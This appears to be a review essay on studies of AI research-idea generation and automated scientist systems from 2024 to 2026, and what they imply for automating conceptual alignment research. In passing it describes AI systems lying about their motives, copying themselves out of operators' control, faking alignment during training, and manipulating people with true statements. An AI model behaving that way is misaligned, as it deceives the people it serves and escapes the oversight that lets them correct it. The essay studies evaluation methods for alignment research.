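# Evidence from AI research ideation and automated scientist systems, 2024 to 2026, and what it shows about automating conceptual alignment work

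## Conceptual alignment work and the question put to the evidence

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes the aim as building systems that follow instructions and do not "go rogue", for instance by lying about their motives or copying themselves out of their operators' control. Most of these systems are now language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in response to a user's input.

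*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes one leading plan for aligning AI far more capable than today's, which is to give AI systems a growing share of alignment research. Since 2024, researchers have tested how well language models do various parts of scientific research, and those tests are some of the most direct evidence on whether the plan could work. The tests are much more relevant to some parts of alignment research than to others.

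### Research that readers must judge by argument

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, calls work "conceptual research" if it "can't be easily evaluated via empirical feedback loops or formal methods". Empirical feedback loops are experiments whose results can show that a researcher is wrong, and formal methods are the checks that mathematicians and logicians apply to proofs. Conceptual alignment work is alignment research that fits this description, so readers have to judge it by argument.

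In an earlier essay of the same series, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work is judged by a single clear number, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In ordinary experimental science, researchers argue over what a result means, but new data keep constraining the argument. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this second group because its methods of checking are strong. In a third group, which includes philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debate, people think, argue and reach a view without getting to see the answer. He places part of alignment research in this last group, including criticism of approaches that nobody can test yet, accounts of how an AI system might come to cause harm, and overall strategies.

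The definition concerns how people check the work, not the talent it takes. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, because physicists could check it against predictions and mathematics. The boundary also moves over time. Researchers discussed deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training while holding a different goal) as theory before models were capable enough for experiments on it. The relevant question is whether a test exists when somebody has to decide whether to rely on the work.

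One example is judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. The direct test would be to release the model where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, but the argument is supposed to justify that release. People who write such arguments therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that somebody must then decide how much a substitute reveals about the released model, and how to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

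The conclusion drawn from a set of experiments can depend heavily on how their results are combined. Suppose a company runs ten experiments, each with a one-in-five chance of missing deception that is really there. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the assumption that the model cannot tell a test from real use, and that assumption fails one time in five, the chance stays close to one in five. Two researchers could accept every measurement and still disagree by a factor of about two million on the chance that all ten experiments missed the deception.

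Another example is deciding what "honesty" should mean for an AI system. A system that knows far more than the person it is talking to will meet cases that ordinary usage never had to settle. Carlsmith discusses the related case of manipulation and suspects that honesty raises similar problems. An AI system might be able to predict that a person will give opposite answers depending on how it presents a question, and every sentence may be true in both versions. Asking the person for guidance does not help much, because the wording of that request can also affect the answer. A philosopher would propose a definition, test it on cases like this one, and revise either the definition or the judgment about the case. A survey could establish what people think, but hardly whether they are right. The question about the safety argument at least has a true answer, though it may arrive too late to be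 useful. For questions like what honesty means, Carlsmith leaves open whether any answer is correct independently of human practice.

Compare a task that a benchmark can score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI systems to retrain small language models so as to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour. One was deception, which they define as stating something the model "privately knows to be false when pressured". A separate program scores each retrained model and works out how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

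(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

where 1 is a perfect score. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap, and nobody needs persuading of it. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, and they contrast them with alignment problems that people find hard to supervise. Even so, somebody first had to decide what deception is. The system that steers a person with nothing but true sentences falls outside their definition, so a perfect score would leave the question about honesty where it was.

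### Agents, scaffolds and graders

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called a scaffold, passes that text to a code interpreter or a search engine, feeds the result back, stores notes and prompts the model for its next step. A model that uses tools this way over many steps is called an agent. An automated scientist system is a model and scaffold that together go from an idea through experiments to a written paper with little or no human help. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose scaffold runs several versions of an experiment in parallel, marks the ones that crash, and has the model repair those or refine the ones that ran.

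A weak scaffold can hold back a capable model, which makes failures hard to interpret. To address this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the two tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* with a different model in its developer's own scaffold.

A person or a model then has to grade the output. In blind review, graders don't know whether a human or a machine produced the work, so prejudice for or against machines can't sway them. Kirgis and colleagues gave up blinding to get expert graders. In a design they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade the answer. These graders had spent months on the question, but they knew an AI had written the answer, and they had their own solution in mind.

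A cheaper alternative to human grading is an LLM judge, a large language model that does the grading. The reliability of LLM judges varies a good deal from task to task, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) repeats the warning that researchers need to check them against human ratings. For conceptual work, that check is limited by how much the human raters agree with each other.

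### Five abilities, unevenly tested

A research project requires at least five abilities: choosing a question worth asking, proposing an idea for answering it, carrying out the idea, writing up the result, and judging whether the result is right.

Hardly any studies have tested how well AI systems choose research questions. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a model's ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, but they fixed seven topics beforehand and gave both sides the same instructions. Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from existing papers, and Chen and colleagues told their agents which failure to fix and which benchmarks would count. The AI Scientist-v2 had more freedom. Its developers supplied a workshop theme, the system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and the developers picked three.

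Si and colleagues (2024) isolated research ideation, which means proposing a project before anyone has carried out any of it. Every proposal followed one template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan, and the reviewers saw no experiments. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, also examined written proposals, along with some machine-written papers, and asked experts to search for earlier work that the model might have copied. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the 2024 study. This tested how good the ideas were once carried out, but not whether a model could have carried them out, since people did the work.

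Automated scientist systems both carry out research and write it up, and a single mark for the finished paper covers both. A low mark may therefore reflect bad experiments, bad writing or both. Kirgis and colleagues partly separated the two by asking for one mark for quality and another for clarity.

The tests of judgement are mostly indirect. Si and colleagues' system ranked its own ideas using a model they had chosen for its ability to guess which of two submissions a conference had accepted. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, built an LLM judge and also checked it against acceptance decisions. (*Nature* published the article in March 2026, with Lu, Lu and colleagues listed first.) Conferences can accept papers that are wrong, so predicting acceptance is a rather loose test of whether a model can tell right from wrong. Cooper, Oesterheld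 and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, test judgement more directly, since one of their three tests compares models' ratings of argument strength with experts' ratings.

The five abilities are harder to separate in conceptual work because no experiment tests a proposal before readers judge it. Carrying out an argument mostly means writing it down carefully, and the author has to test each step with the same kind of judgement that readers will later apply. An agent with weak judgement can still make good progress on a benchmark by trying many things and keeping what scores well, but it is not obvious how it would choose what to keep without a score.

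### What the studies leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from empirical machine learning, where researchers train or prompt models and measure what happens. In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues deliberately excluded position papers, surveys and analysis papers because, they explain in a footnote, "their evaluation tends to be very subjective". That rule is sensible for a controlled comparison, but it leaves out the kinds of paper most like conceptual work. Yamada and colleagues' system runs only computational experiments. Kirgis and colleagues set open-ended questions, but answers had to be supported by data and experiments. Cooper and colleagues test reasoning about philosophy and AI risk, but on short, self-contained items rather than whole research projects.

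The question is how much AI systems' success or failure at empirical machine learning shows about their ability to do research that people can judge only by argument. Carlsmith hopes that automated empirical research will help people learn to evaluate conceptual research, while Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers will struggle to catch.

Conceptual work is also harder to grade. After experts rate an empirical proposal, someone can run the experiment and ask for a second round of grades, as Si and colleagues did in 2025. An argument about a system that nobody has yet released can't be checked this way, at least not in time. Carlsmith considers the human record of evaluating conceptual research fairly weak, with lasting disagreements. He adds that analytic philosophers do agree to a reasonable extent on what counts as a good argument or a forceful objection,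 even when they disagree about the conclusion. A study could use that agreement as a grading standard, but it would measure the quality of the arguments and only indirectly the truth of their conclusions.

The age of the models matters as well. The table lists the main studies with the models they tested.

| Kind of study | Study | Model tested | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ideas on paper | Si and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 experts, blind |
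| The same pool of ideas, carried out by people | Si and colleagues, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58 experts, blind |
| Search for copied ideas | Gupta and Pruthi, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 40 of 50 documents; the first AI Scientist for the rest | 13 experts told to look for copying; authors of the source papers confirmed |
| Whole papers | Yamada and colleagues, 2025 | Several, with reasoning models such as o1 for revising the text | Workshop reviewers, blind |
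| Whole papers | Yamada and colleagues, 2026 | Many, older and newer | The same workshop reviewers; an LLM judge |
| Open research questions | Kirgis and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in one repeat | Authors of the unpublished papers, not blind |
| Alignment failures with benchmarks | Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmarks, some of them scored by an LLM judge |
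| Conceptual reasoning | Cooper and colleagues, 2026 | Many, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5 | Comparison with expert ratings; consistency checks; answer keys |

The 2024 ideation results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as do those of the 2025 study in which people carried out the ideas, because it drew on the same pool of ideas. The mid-2026 results on research by agents come from Claude Opus 4.8 and, in one repeat, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Older and newer models were given the same test in only two rows, the LLM judge's comparison of whole papers and the conceptual reasoning tests. In the other rows, the task and the graders change along with the model, so any of the three could explain a better or worse result in 2026 than in 2024.

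## Blind comparisons of AI and expert research ideas

Most early studies of AI research ideas did not compare them with human ideas. For example, *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* (Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of 460 ideas that Claude-2 and GPT-4 derived from computer science papers. The raters had written those papers, so they knew the subject well. Ratings like these can show that an idea is acceptable, but not whether an expert would have had a better one.

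Si and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers, some to write ideas and others to review them blind alongside ideas from a generator built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts'. The model is long outdated, but the study's design is still worth examining closely because later studies changed parts of it and got different results.

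### How the generator produced its ideas

The generator first looked for papers related to a given topic. Claude wrote a series of queries to Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. Each query could search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's reference list. The generator kept the top 20 papers from each query and stopped once it had 120. Claude then scored each paper from 1 to 10 according to whether it was relevant, reported computational experiments and might inspire new projects.

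Next, Claude wrote 4,000 "seed" ideas on each topic. The prompt included worked examples of good ideas and the titles and abstracts of ten papers that the program drew at random from the highest-scoring ones. It also listed the titles of all the ideas Claude had already written, with an instruction not to repeat them. Si and colleagues wanted a very large pool to search because they expected only a small fraction of the ideas to be good.

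Claude repeated itself anyway. The researchers used a small model to convert each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then deleted any idea whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. Only about 5% of the ideas remained.

The last step was to rank the remaining proposals. To choose a model for this, Si and colleagues collected 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine learning conference, and converted them into project proposals. They then paired accepted papers with rejected ones and asked several models to guess which had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. Models did poorly when asked for a score directly, so the researchers ranked the proposals in a five-round tournament. In each round, Claude compared pairs of proposals that had similar scores so far and gave a point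 to the one it judged better. When the researchers tested this method on the ICLR papers, the ten papers it ranked highest had an average score of 6.42 from human reviewers, and the ten it ranked lowest had an average of 4.69.

### How the researchers made the comparison fair

Forty-nine experts, most of them PhD students, wrote one idea each. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas reviewers scored highest received another $1,000 each. Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Twenty-four people did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea.

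The reviewers saw ideas from three conditions, with 49 ideas in each:

- ideas written by the experts
- AI ideas that finished at the top of Claude's tournament
- AI ideas that Chenglei Si, the first author, picked by hand from the generator's output

Si's choice matched the tournament's result in 17 cases. The hand-picked condition estimates how good the generator's best ideas were, but the estimate also depends on a person's judgement. Before the experiment, Si expected the AI ideas to win, while the other two authors expected no difference.

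People and models might prefer different subjects, and reviewers might then reward the subject instead of the idea. Fixing the topics prevented this. Each expert chose one of seven topics, and the generator supplied an idea on the same one, so each condition had, for instance, 11 ideas on factuality and 4 on bias. The other topics were coding, safety, multilingual tasks, mathematics and uncertainty. All seven concerned prompting, which means improving a model's answers by changing the instructions it receives.

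Writing style could also reveal whether a person or an AI wrote a proposal. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model then edited them into one style. Si checked each human proposal to make sure the edit had not changed its content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging about 1,190 words against 900 for the human ones. Longer proposals may look more thorough, but they also give reviewers more to criticise.

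### The scores and the three statistical tests

Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 on five measures. The table gives the averages and the number of statistical tests, out of three, in which the AI ideas differed significantly from the human ones.

| Measure | Human | AI | AI, hand-picked | Tests passed: AI | Tests passed: AI, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 | 3 | 3 |
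| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 | 2 | 3 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 | 0 | 2 |

On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea was "somewhat novel" but differed too little from existing ideas to make a new paper. A score of 6 meant that it probably differed enough. The average AI idea was therefore closer than the average human idea to being novel enough for a paper, but it still scored below 6.

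The researchers ran three tests because a standard significance test assumes that data points are independent, and reviews are not. Two reviews of one excellent idea will probably both be high, and a generous reviewer will raise the score of every idea they read. The first test treated each review as independent anyway. The second averaged the reviews of each idea, which left 49 data points per condition. The third subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas from their average for AI ideas, so that generous and harsh reviewers would not distort the result. In this test, 70 reviewers scored the AI ideas 0.94 points higher for novelty on average. The researchers used a stricter significance threshold in all three tests to account for the number of comparisons.

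The AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests, whether or not they were hand-picked. On excitement, only the hand-picked ideas scored significantly higher in all three. The hand-picked ideas also had significantly higher overall scores in two tests, but narrowly missed significance in the test that averaged reviews by idea (p = 0.06, where the cut-off is 0.05). Feasibility scores did not differ significantly in any test, but Si and colleagues say that their study was too small to settle whether the AI ideas were slightly less feasible.

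### How much the novelty result shows

Reviewers often disagreed about individual ideas. To measure this, Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half placed those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement on the same measure was 66.0% in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for the ICLR papers, where reviewers could see experimental results.

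A difference between averages can be real even when individual reviewers often disagree, because averaging more than 100 reviews per condition cancels much of the noise. But the scores are a poor guide to whether a particular idea is good. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that most reviewers share. If reviewers tend to mistake unfamiliar wording for a new idea, ideas with unfamiliar wording will score too high on novelty however many reviews are collected.

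LLM judges did even worse. The best, Claude's pairwise ranker, agreed with the human reviewers on 53.3% of ideas. GPT-4o agreed on 45.0% when it compared pairs, and the reviewer from the first AI Scientist system agreed on 43.3%. Claude had done much better at predicting which ICLR papers were accepted, but its skill at judging completed projects did not transfer well to untested ideas.

The human ideas were also weaker than the word "expert" suggests. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had thought of their idea on the spot. On average, they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was close to a typical idea for them. The generator wrote 28,000 seed ideas across the seven topics to produce its 49 final ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a review of the field, therefore describes the study as a comparison of two processes for generating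 and selecting ideas.

The huge pool may not explain the novelty scores, though. A large pool helps only if the selection process finds the good ideas in it, and Claude's ranker was barely better than chance at predicting what reviewers would like. Si's hand-picking raised the overall score by 0.49 points but novelty by only 0.17. Plausibly, reviewers found most of the generator's ideas fairly novel, and careful selection mainly removed ideas with other faults.

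Those faults show up in the overall scores. Across all ideas, the overall score correlated strongly with novelty (0.725, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and hardly at all with feasibility (0.097). From that pattern, one would expect a 0.8-point advantage in novelty to bring an overall advantage of nearly 0.6 points. The tournament's AI ideas had an overall advantage of only 0.17 points, so something other than novelty must have counted against them.

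In their written comments, reviewers complained that AI proposals were vague about how to carry out key steps, left out obvious comparisons, or relied on assumptions that were unlikely to hold. One proposal tested question answering on StereoSet, a dataset that contains statements and no questions. Another required retraining BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which few PhD students could afford. Human ideas were more often small extensions of existing work, but reviewers thought they were better grounded. One reviewer wrote that a human idea wouldn't be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work".

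In the 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues found that scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas once researchers had carried them out. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence about first impressions. Reviewers who read a short proposal found Claude's ideas more novel than ideas researchers had produced in an afternoon.

### Later comparisons with newer models

The later studies each kept some of this design and changed the rest, so none of them simply repeats it with a better model.

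The comparison closest in form comes from physics. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) collected four one-page plans for each of eight research projects that experts had conceived. A researcher who worked on the subject wrote one plan, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 each wrote one in a single attempt. Four of the study's authors scored the 32 plans blind, giving the human plans an average of 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51.

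This result can't confirm or refute the novelty finding, because the ideas were human in every case. It concerns planning, and the 2024 study had also found no significant difference in feasibility. Although the averages were equal, the human plan scored higher in five of the eight projects, and one very weak human plan, which scored 2.4 out of 5, pulled the human average down. The blinding was also imperfect, since the reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. They recognised AI plans by their tidy five-step structure and round-number timelines, and human plans by specific citations and insider jargon.

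*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) tested novelty and found the opposite result. It examined research questions, which come before any proposal for answering them. The human questions came from recent computer science papers among the most cited in their subfields. A language model reconstructed the question behind each paper, and human checkers approved all 50 reconstructions they examined. GPT-5.5 then read the earlier work that had influenced the paper and wrote five questions of its own.

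For 50 papers, two experts compared the human question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, without knowing which was which. They picked the less obvious question, a test of one part of novelty. The first expert picked the human question in 78% of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14%. The second picked the human question in 56% and GPT-5.5's in 38%. The rest were ties.

GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a decline in ability is unlikely to explain the reversal. The two studies also used very different human ideas. In 2024, the AI ideas were compared with quick ideas of roughly median quality. In the later study, they were compared with questions that had led to successful papers, and a question reconstructed from a finished paper may include insights that the researchers gained only while doing the work. Si and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2024 and planned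 a further comparison with papers accepted at a major conference. Two experts and 50 pairs are also a small basis for a general conclusion. Together, the two studies suggest that language models' ideas can seem more original than those an expert produces in a few hours, but less original than experts' best published work.

The experts in the 2026 test complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, a much larger comparison, found a related pattern. It used a language model to sort 11,683 ideas from published papers, and ideas from nine newer models, by the kind of gap each idea was meant to fill. Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas proposed to connect separate pieces of existing work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Someone who read hundreds of these proposals would notice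 the repetition, but a reviewer who reads only one may find the combination fresh. Reviewers in the 2024 study read between two and seven ideas each.

The largest blind study with newer models compared AI ideas only with each other. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists compare pairs of AI proposals, and collected over 6,000 judgements. GPT-5.1 came first, and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked well above the older GPT-4o. The scaffold also mattered a lot. AI-Researcher lifted DeepSeek V3.2 from seventh place to second, a gain large enough for it to win about 73% of direct comparisons with the plain model. Every other scaffold tested on DeepSeek V3.2 made its ideas worse. Newer models have therefore improved on older ones, but the ranking can't show where a human expert would place.

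Experts in Ideation Arena agreed with each other on 56.8% of comparisons for overall quality, which is close to the 2024 figure, though the measure was different. The ranking hardly changed when Chen and colleagues recalculated it with a random half of the experts. This supports the above interpretation of the 2024 study, that averages over many reviewers can be stable even when individual judgements are not.

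In both 2026 comparisons with humans, newer LLM judges rated the AI's work more favorably than the human reviewers did. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the AI physics plans almost one point higher than the human ones, while the human reviewers saw no difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's research question in 82% of the 50 cases. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that human experts had already judged. The models gave reasons much like the experts', but their novelty scores differed considerably from the experts'. High novelty scores from an LLM judge alone are therefore weak evidence that experts would agree.

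### Research that the comparisons left out

Si and colleagues excluded position papers, surveys and analysis papers, which is the limit that matters most for conceptual alignment work. Their template would have kept such work out anyway, because a proposal had to include an experiment plan and at least two test cases, one showing an existing method failing and one showing the new method succeeding. Someone proposing a better definition of honesty for AI systems would have no experiment plan or test cases to give. Even the safety topic was limited to prompting methods that make models more secure, more private or harder to attack. In Ideation Arena, Chen and colleagues similarly removed surveys, benchmarks and evaluation papers and kept only work that proposes a method.

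The 2024 study therefore excluded the kinds of research its authors expected to be hardest to judge, and its reviewers still agreed only slightly more often than chance. If reviewers disagree more about conceptual proposals, a blind comparison would need many more reviews. If the random spread in scores doubled, detecting the same difference would take about four times as many reviews, or roughly 1,200 instead of 298.

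However, reviewers might agree more about whether a finished conceptual argument is sound than about whether an untried experiment will work. Si and colleagues think their reviewers disagreed mainly because they had to judge ideas without seeing any results, whereas a reader of a finished conceptual paper has the whole argument. Carlsmith also observes that philosophers often agree on what counts as a good argument. A blind comparison of complete arguments written by experts and by models could test whether reviewers agree more, but the studies described here compared only proposals, plans and research questions.

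The nearest evidence comes from social science, where researchers often work with competing interpretations of the same facts. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models the central puzzle and background of recent papers, but not the papers' hypotheses, and asked for new ones. The 6,749 scientists who responded rated hypotheses generated from their own papers. Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in biology, medicine or chemistry did.

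Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in such fields because there is no consensus for them to imitate. If that is right, models should find conceptual alignment work difficult too, since its experts disagree about basic questions. But the scientists rated only AI hypotheses, and each field had its own raters. Social scientists may be harsher judges, and the study can't rule that out because the same people didn't also score human hypotheses.

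## What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Reviewers in the 2024 study could only predict how good each project would be. Si and colleagues had limited the ideas to prompting partly so that a researcher could carry one out without much computing hardware. In their 2025 follow-up, they recruited people to carry out the ideas. An idea's ideation-execution gap is the change in its scores between the written proposal and the finished project.

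### How the projects worked

The researchers gave each participant a random idea from the topics that participant preferred, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen people carried out a human idea and 24 an AI idea. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages, and they spent 103 hours on average. They earned $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, and they could publish the work. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers and code blind. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, and spent about 52 minutes on each review, compared with half an hour in 2024.

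Participants could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. They had to list every change they wanted, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. On average, human ideas needed 2.9 changes and AI ideas needed 3.1. Typical changes were switching to a newer model, adding a comparison or writing a prompt that the proposal had only described. One AI proposal relied partly on a dataset that does not exist, so the participant dropped that part.

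Poor implementation probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas lost ground. Reviewers compared each paper with the original outline and rated faithfulness almost equally, at 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. People working on human ideas spent longer, 113 hours against 94, which may have helped those projects a little, but people working on AI ideas said they knew their topic better.

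The drop-outs are a bigger concern. Sixty-six people joined and 43 finished. One participant found the assigned idea so vague that they had to invent part of the method, and the researchers ended that project. Si and colleagues say the others left for personal reasons. But people may be quicker to leave a project that is going badly, whatever reason they give. This would bias the comparison if it happened more often with one kind of idea. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of drop-outs from each group.

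### Scores before and after

The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10, with each idea counted once. The last column is the difference between the two changes.

| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 |
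| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.12 | −1.88 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 |

The strong result is in the last column, where the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' on all four measures, with p-values from 0.001 to 0.025. This comparison sets each idea's final score against its own first score, so initial differences in quality matter little and it needs fewer projects than most. Harsher reviewing in the second round can't explain the result, because the human ideas went through the same reviews and their scores barely fell on three of the four measures.

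The study shows that the AI ideas lost the lead they had on paper, but the evidence that the human ideas ended up better is much weaker. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, and if each review counts as a separate data point, the lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. But reviews of the same project are not independent, and when each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.59). Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they say their sample was too small to confirm it.

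Neither group did well in absolute terms. Both groups' average overall scores were below 4, which on the review form meant "Ok but not good enough", a rejection at a major conference.

### Were the executed ideas typical?

Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores may be regression to the mean. In 2024, two to four reviewers scored each idea, and they often disagreed, so every score depended partly on luck. If a group of ideas has unusually high first scores, new reviewers will tend to score it lower even if the ideas have not changed.

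The executed AI ideas did have unusually high first scores. They averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 2024 averages of 5.48 for the ideas that won Claude's tournament and 5.57 for those Chenglei Si picked by hand. The main text of the 2025 paper refers only to "the AI condition" and doesn't specify which of these two sets the 24 ideas came from. Their first scores are closer to the hand-picked set on all four measures, which suggests but doesn't prove that they came from that set. The executed human ideas started slightly low, at 4.83 compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas.

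A rough check is to measure each group's fall from the average of its full 2024 set. This calculation uses the published averages but appears in neither paper:

- AI ideas: 5.48 − 4.12 = 1.36, or 5.57 − 4.12 = 1.45 with the hand-picked average
- Human ideas: 5.10 − 4.78 = 0.32
- Difference: 1.04 to 1.13, instead of the reported 1.83

Regression to the mean could therefore account for about two-fifths of the reported difference in effectiveness. The same calculation gives differences of 1.21 to 1.48 for excitement and 0.70 to 1.19 for the overall score, also smaller than reported. For novelty it gives 0.93 to 1.09, about the same as reported. The AI ideas still fall further on every measure, but whether the smaller differences would be statistically significant can't be determined from the averages alone.

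This check may correct too much. It treats the high first scores of the executed AI ideas as pure luck, but some of those ideas may have been better proposals than average. A random draw of 24 ideas from a set of 49 would rarely average half a point above the whole set, so the mix of topics or the drop-outs may partly explain the gap.

First scores predicted final scores poorly. For effectiveness, the correlation between the two was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement among AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 24 ideas, though, a correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero. The scores could have been mostly noise, or reviewers could have consistently rewarded qualities that make no difference to the finished project.

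### What reviewers missed in the proposals

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments from both rounds by subject. Many reviewers in the first round had assumed that the method would work and judged how good the resulting paper would be, while almost all reviewers in the second round discussed how well the method had worked. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was meant to make a model's answers more empathetic, but a reviewer of the finished project pointed out that it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

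Reviewers seem to have cared similarly about effectiveness in both rounds, although in the first they had to guess how effective each idea would be. The correlation between effectiveness and overall score was 0.64 across the ideas in the 2024 study and 0.65 across the finished projects.

One human-written safety idea shows how much a finished project can add to a proposal. The idea was to make a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge, without retraining it. One copy of the model would spot questions on forbidden topics, a second would deflect them, a third would answer everything else, and a fourth would check the result. It was hard to tell from the proposal whether this would work. The participant tested it on multiple-choice questions about knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking that could help someone cause serious harm. Accuracy fell from 48–71%, depending on the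 subject, to 25–27%, about what guessing among four answers would give. On a general knowledge test, it fell only from 61% to 58%. Even so, reviewers gave the project an average overall score of 5.3, just below the standard for acceptance.

Other weaknesses were in the design of the experiments. Reviewers of the finished projects complained much more often about missing comparisons, unusual metrics, high computing costs and methods that might not work elsewhere. Some of these problems were hard to see until somebody had written and run the code.

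Dropping human evaluation from some projects explains very little of the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness. Six AI ideas proposed having people evaluate the results, and participants replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. No human idea needed that change, so the study may have been unfair to the AI ideas in this respect. For one of the six, a reviewer of the proposal had thought the planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project then criticised the lack of human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the extra fall was 1.87 instead of 1.83.

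The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because an experiment can't show whether somebody has had the same idea before. A method may look more familiar once someone has worked out the details, or reviewers who were disappointed by the results may have marked the project down on everything. Changes in the novelty score did correlate closely with changes in the overall score (0.81), though less closely with changes in effectiveness (0.43). If disappointment lowered the novelty scores, the second round had its own bias, and its scores are not simply a corrected version of the first round's.

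### Conceptual work usually has no second round

Carrying out the ideas corrected the experts' first judgement because it gave reviewers information nobody had when they read the proposals. Writing out a conceptual argument in full would expose some of the same faults, such as vague steps, missing comparisons with rival views and unlikely assumptions. But it would not produce a measurement like the one that showed "Empathetic Cascading Networks" was little better than a basic prompt. A second group of reviewers would have more text to judge, and a mistaken argument that persuaded the first group might well persuade them too.

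The 2025 study shows that experts can overrate AI proposals as a group, at least in a field they know well. Every idea in the study was a prompting method, so it doesn't show that experts overrate AI systems' conceptual proposals. If they did, it would probably take much longer for anyone to notice.

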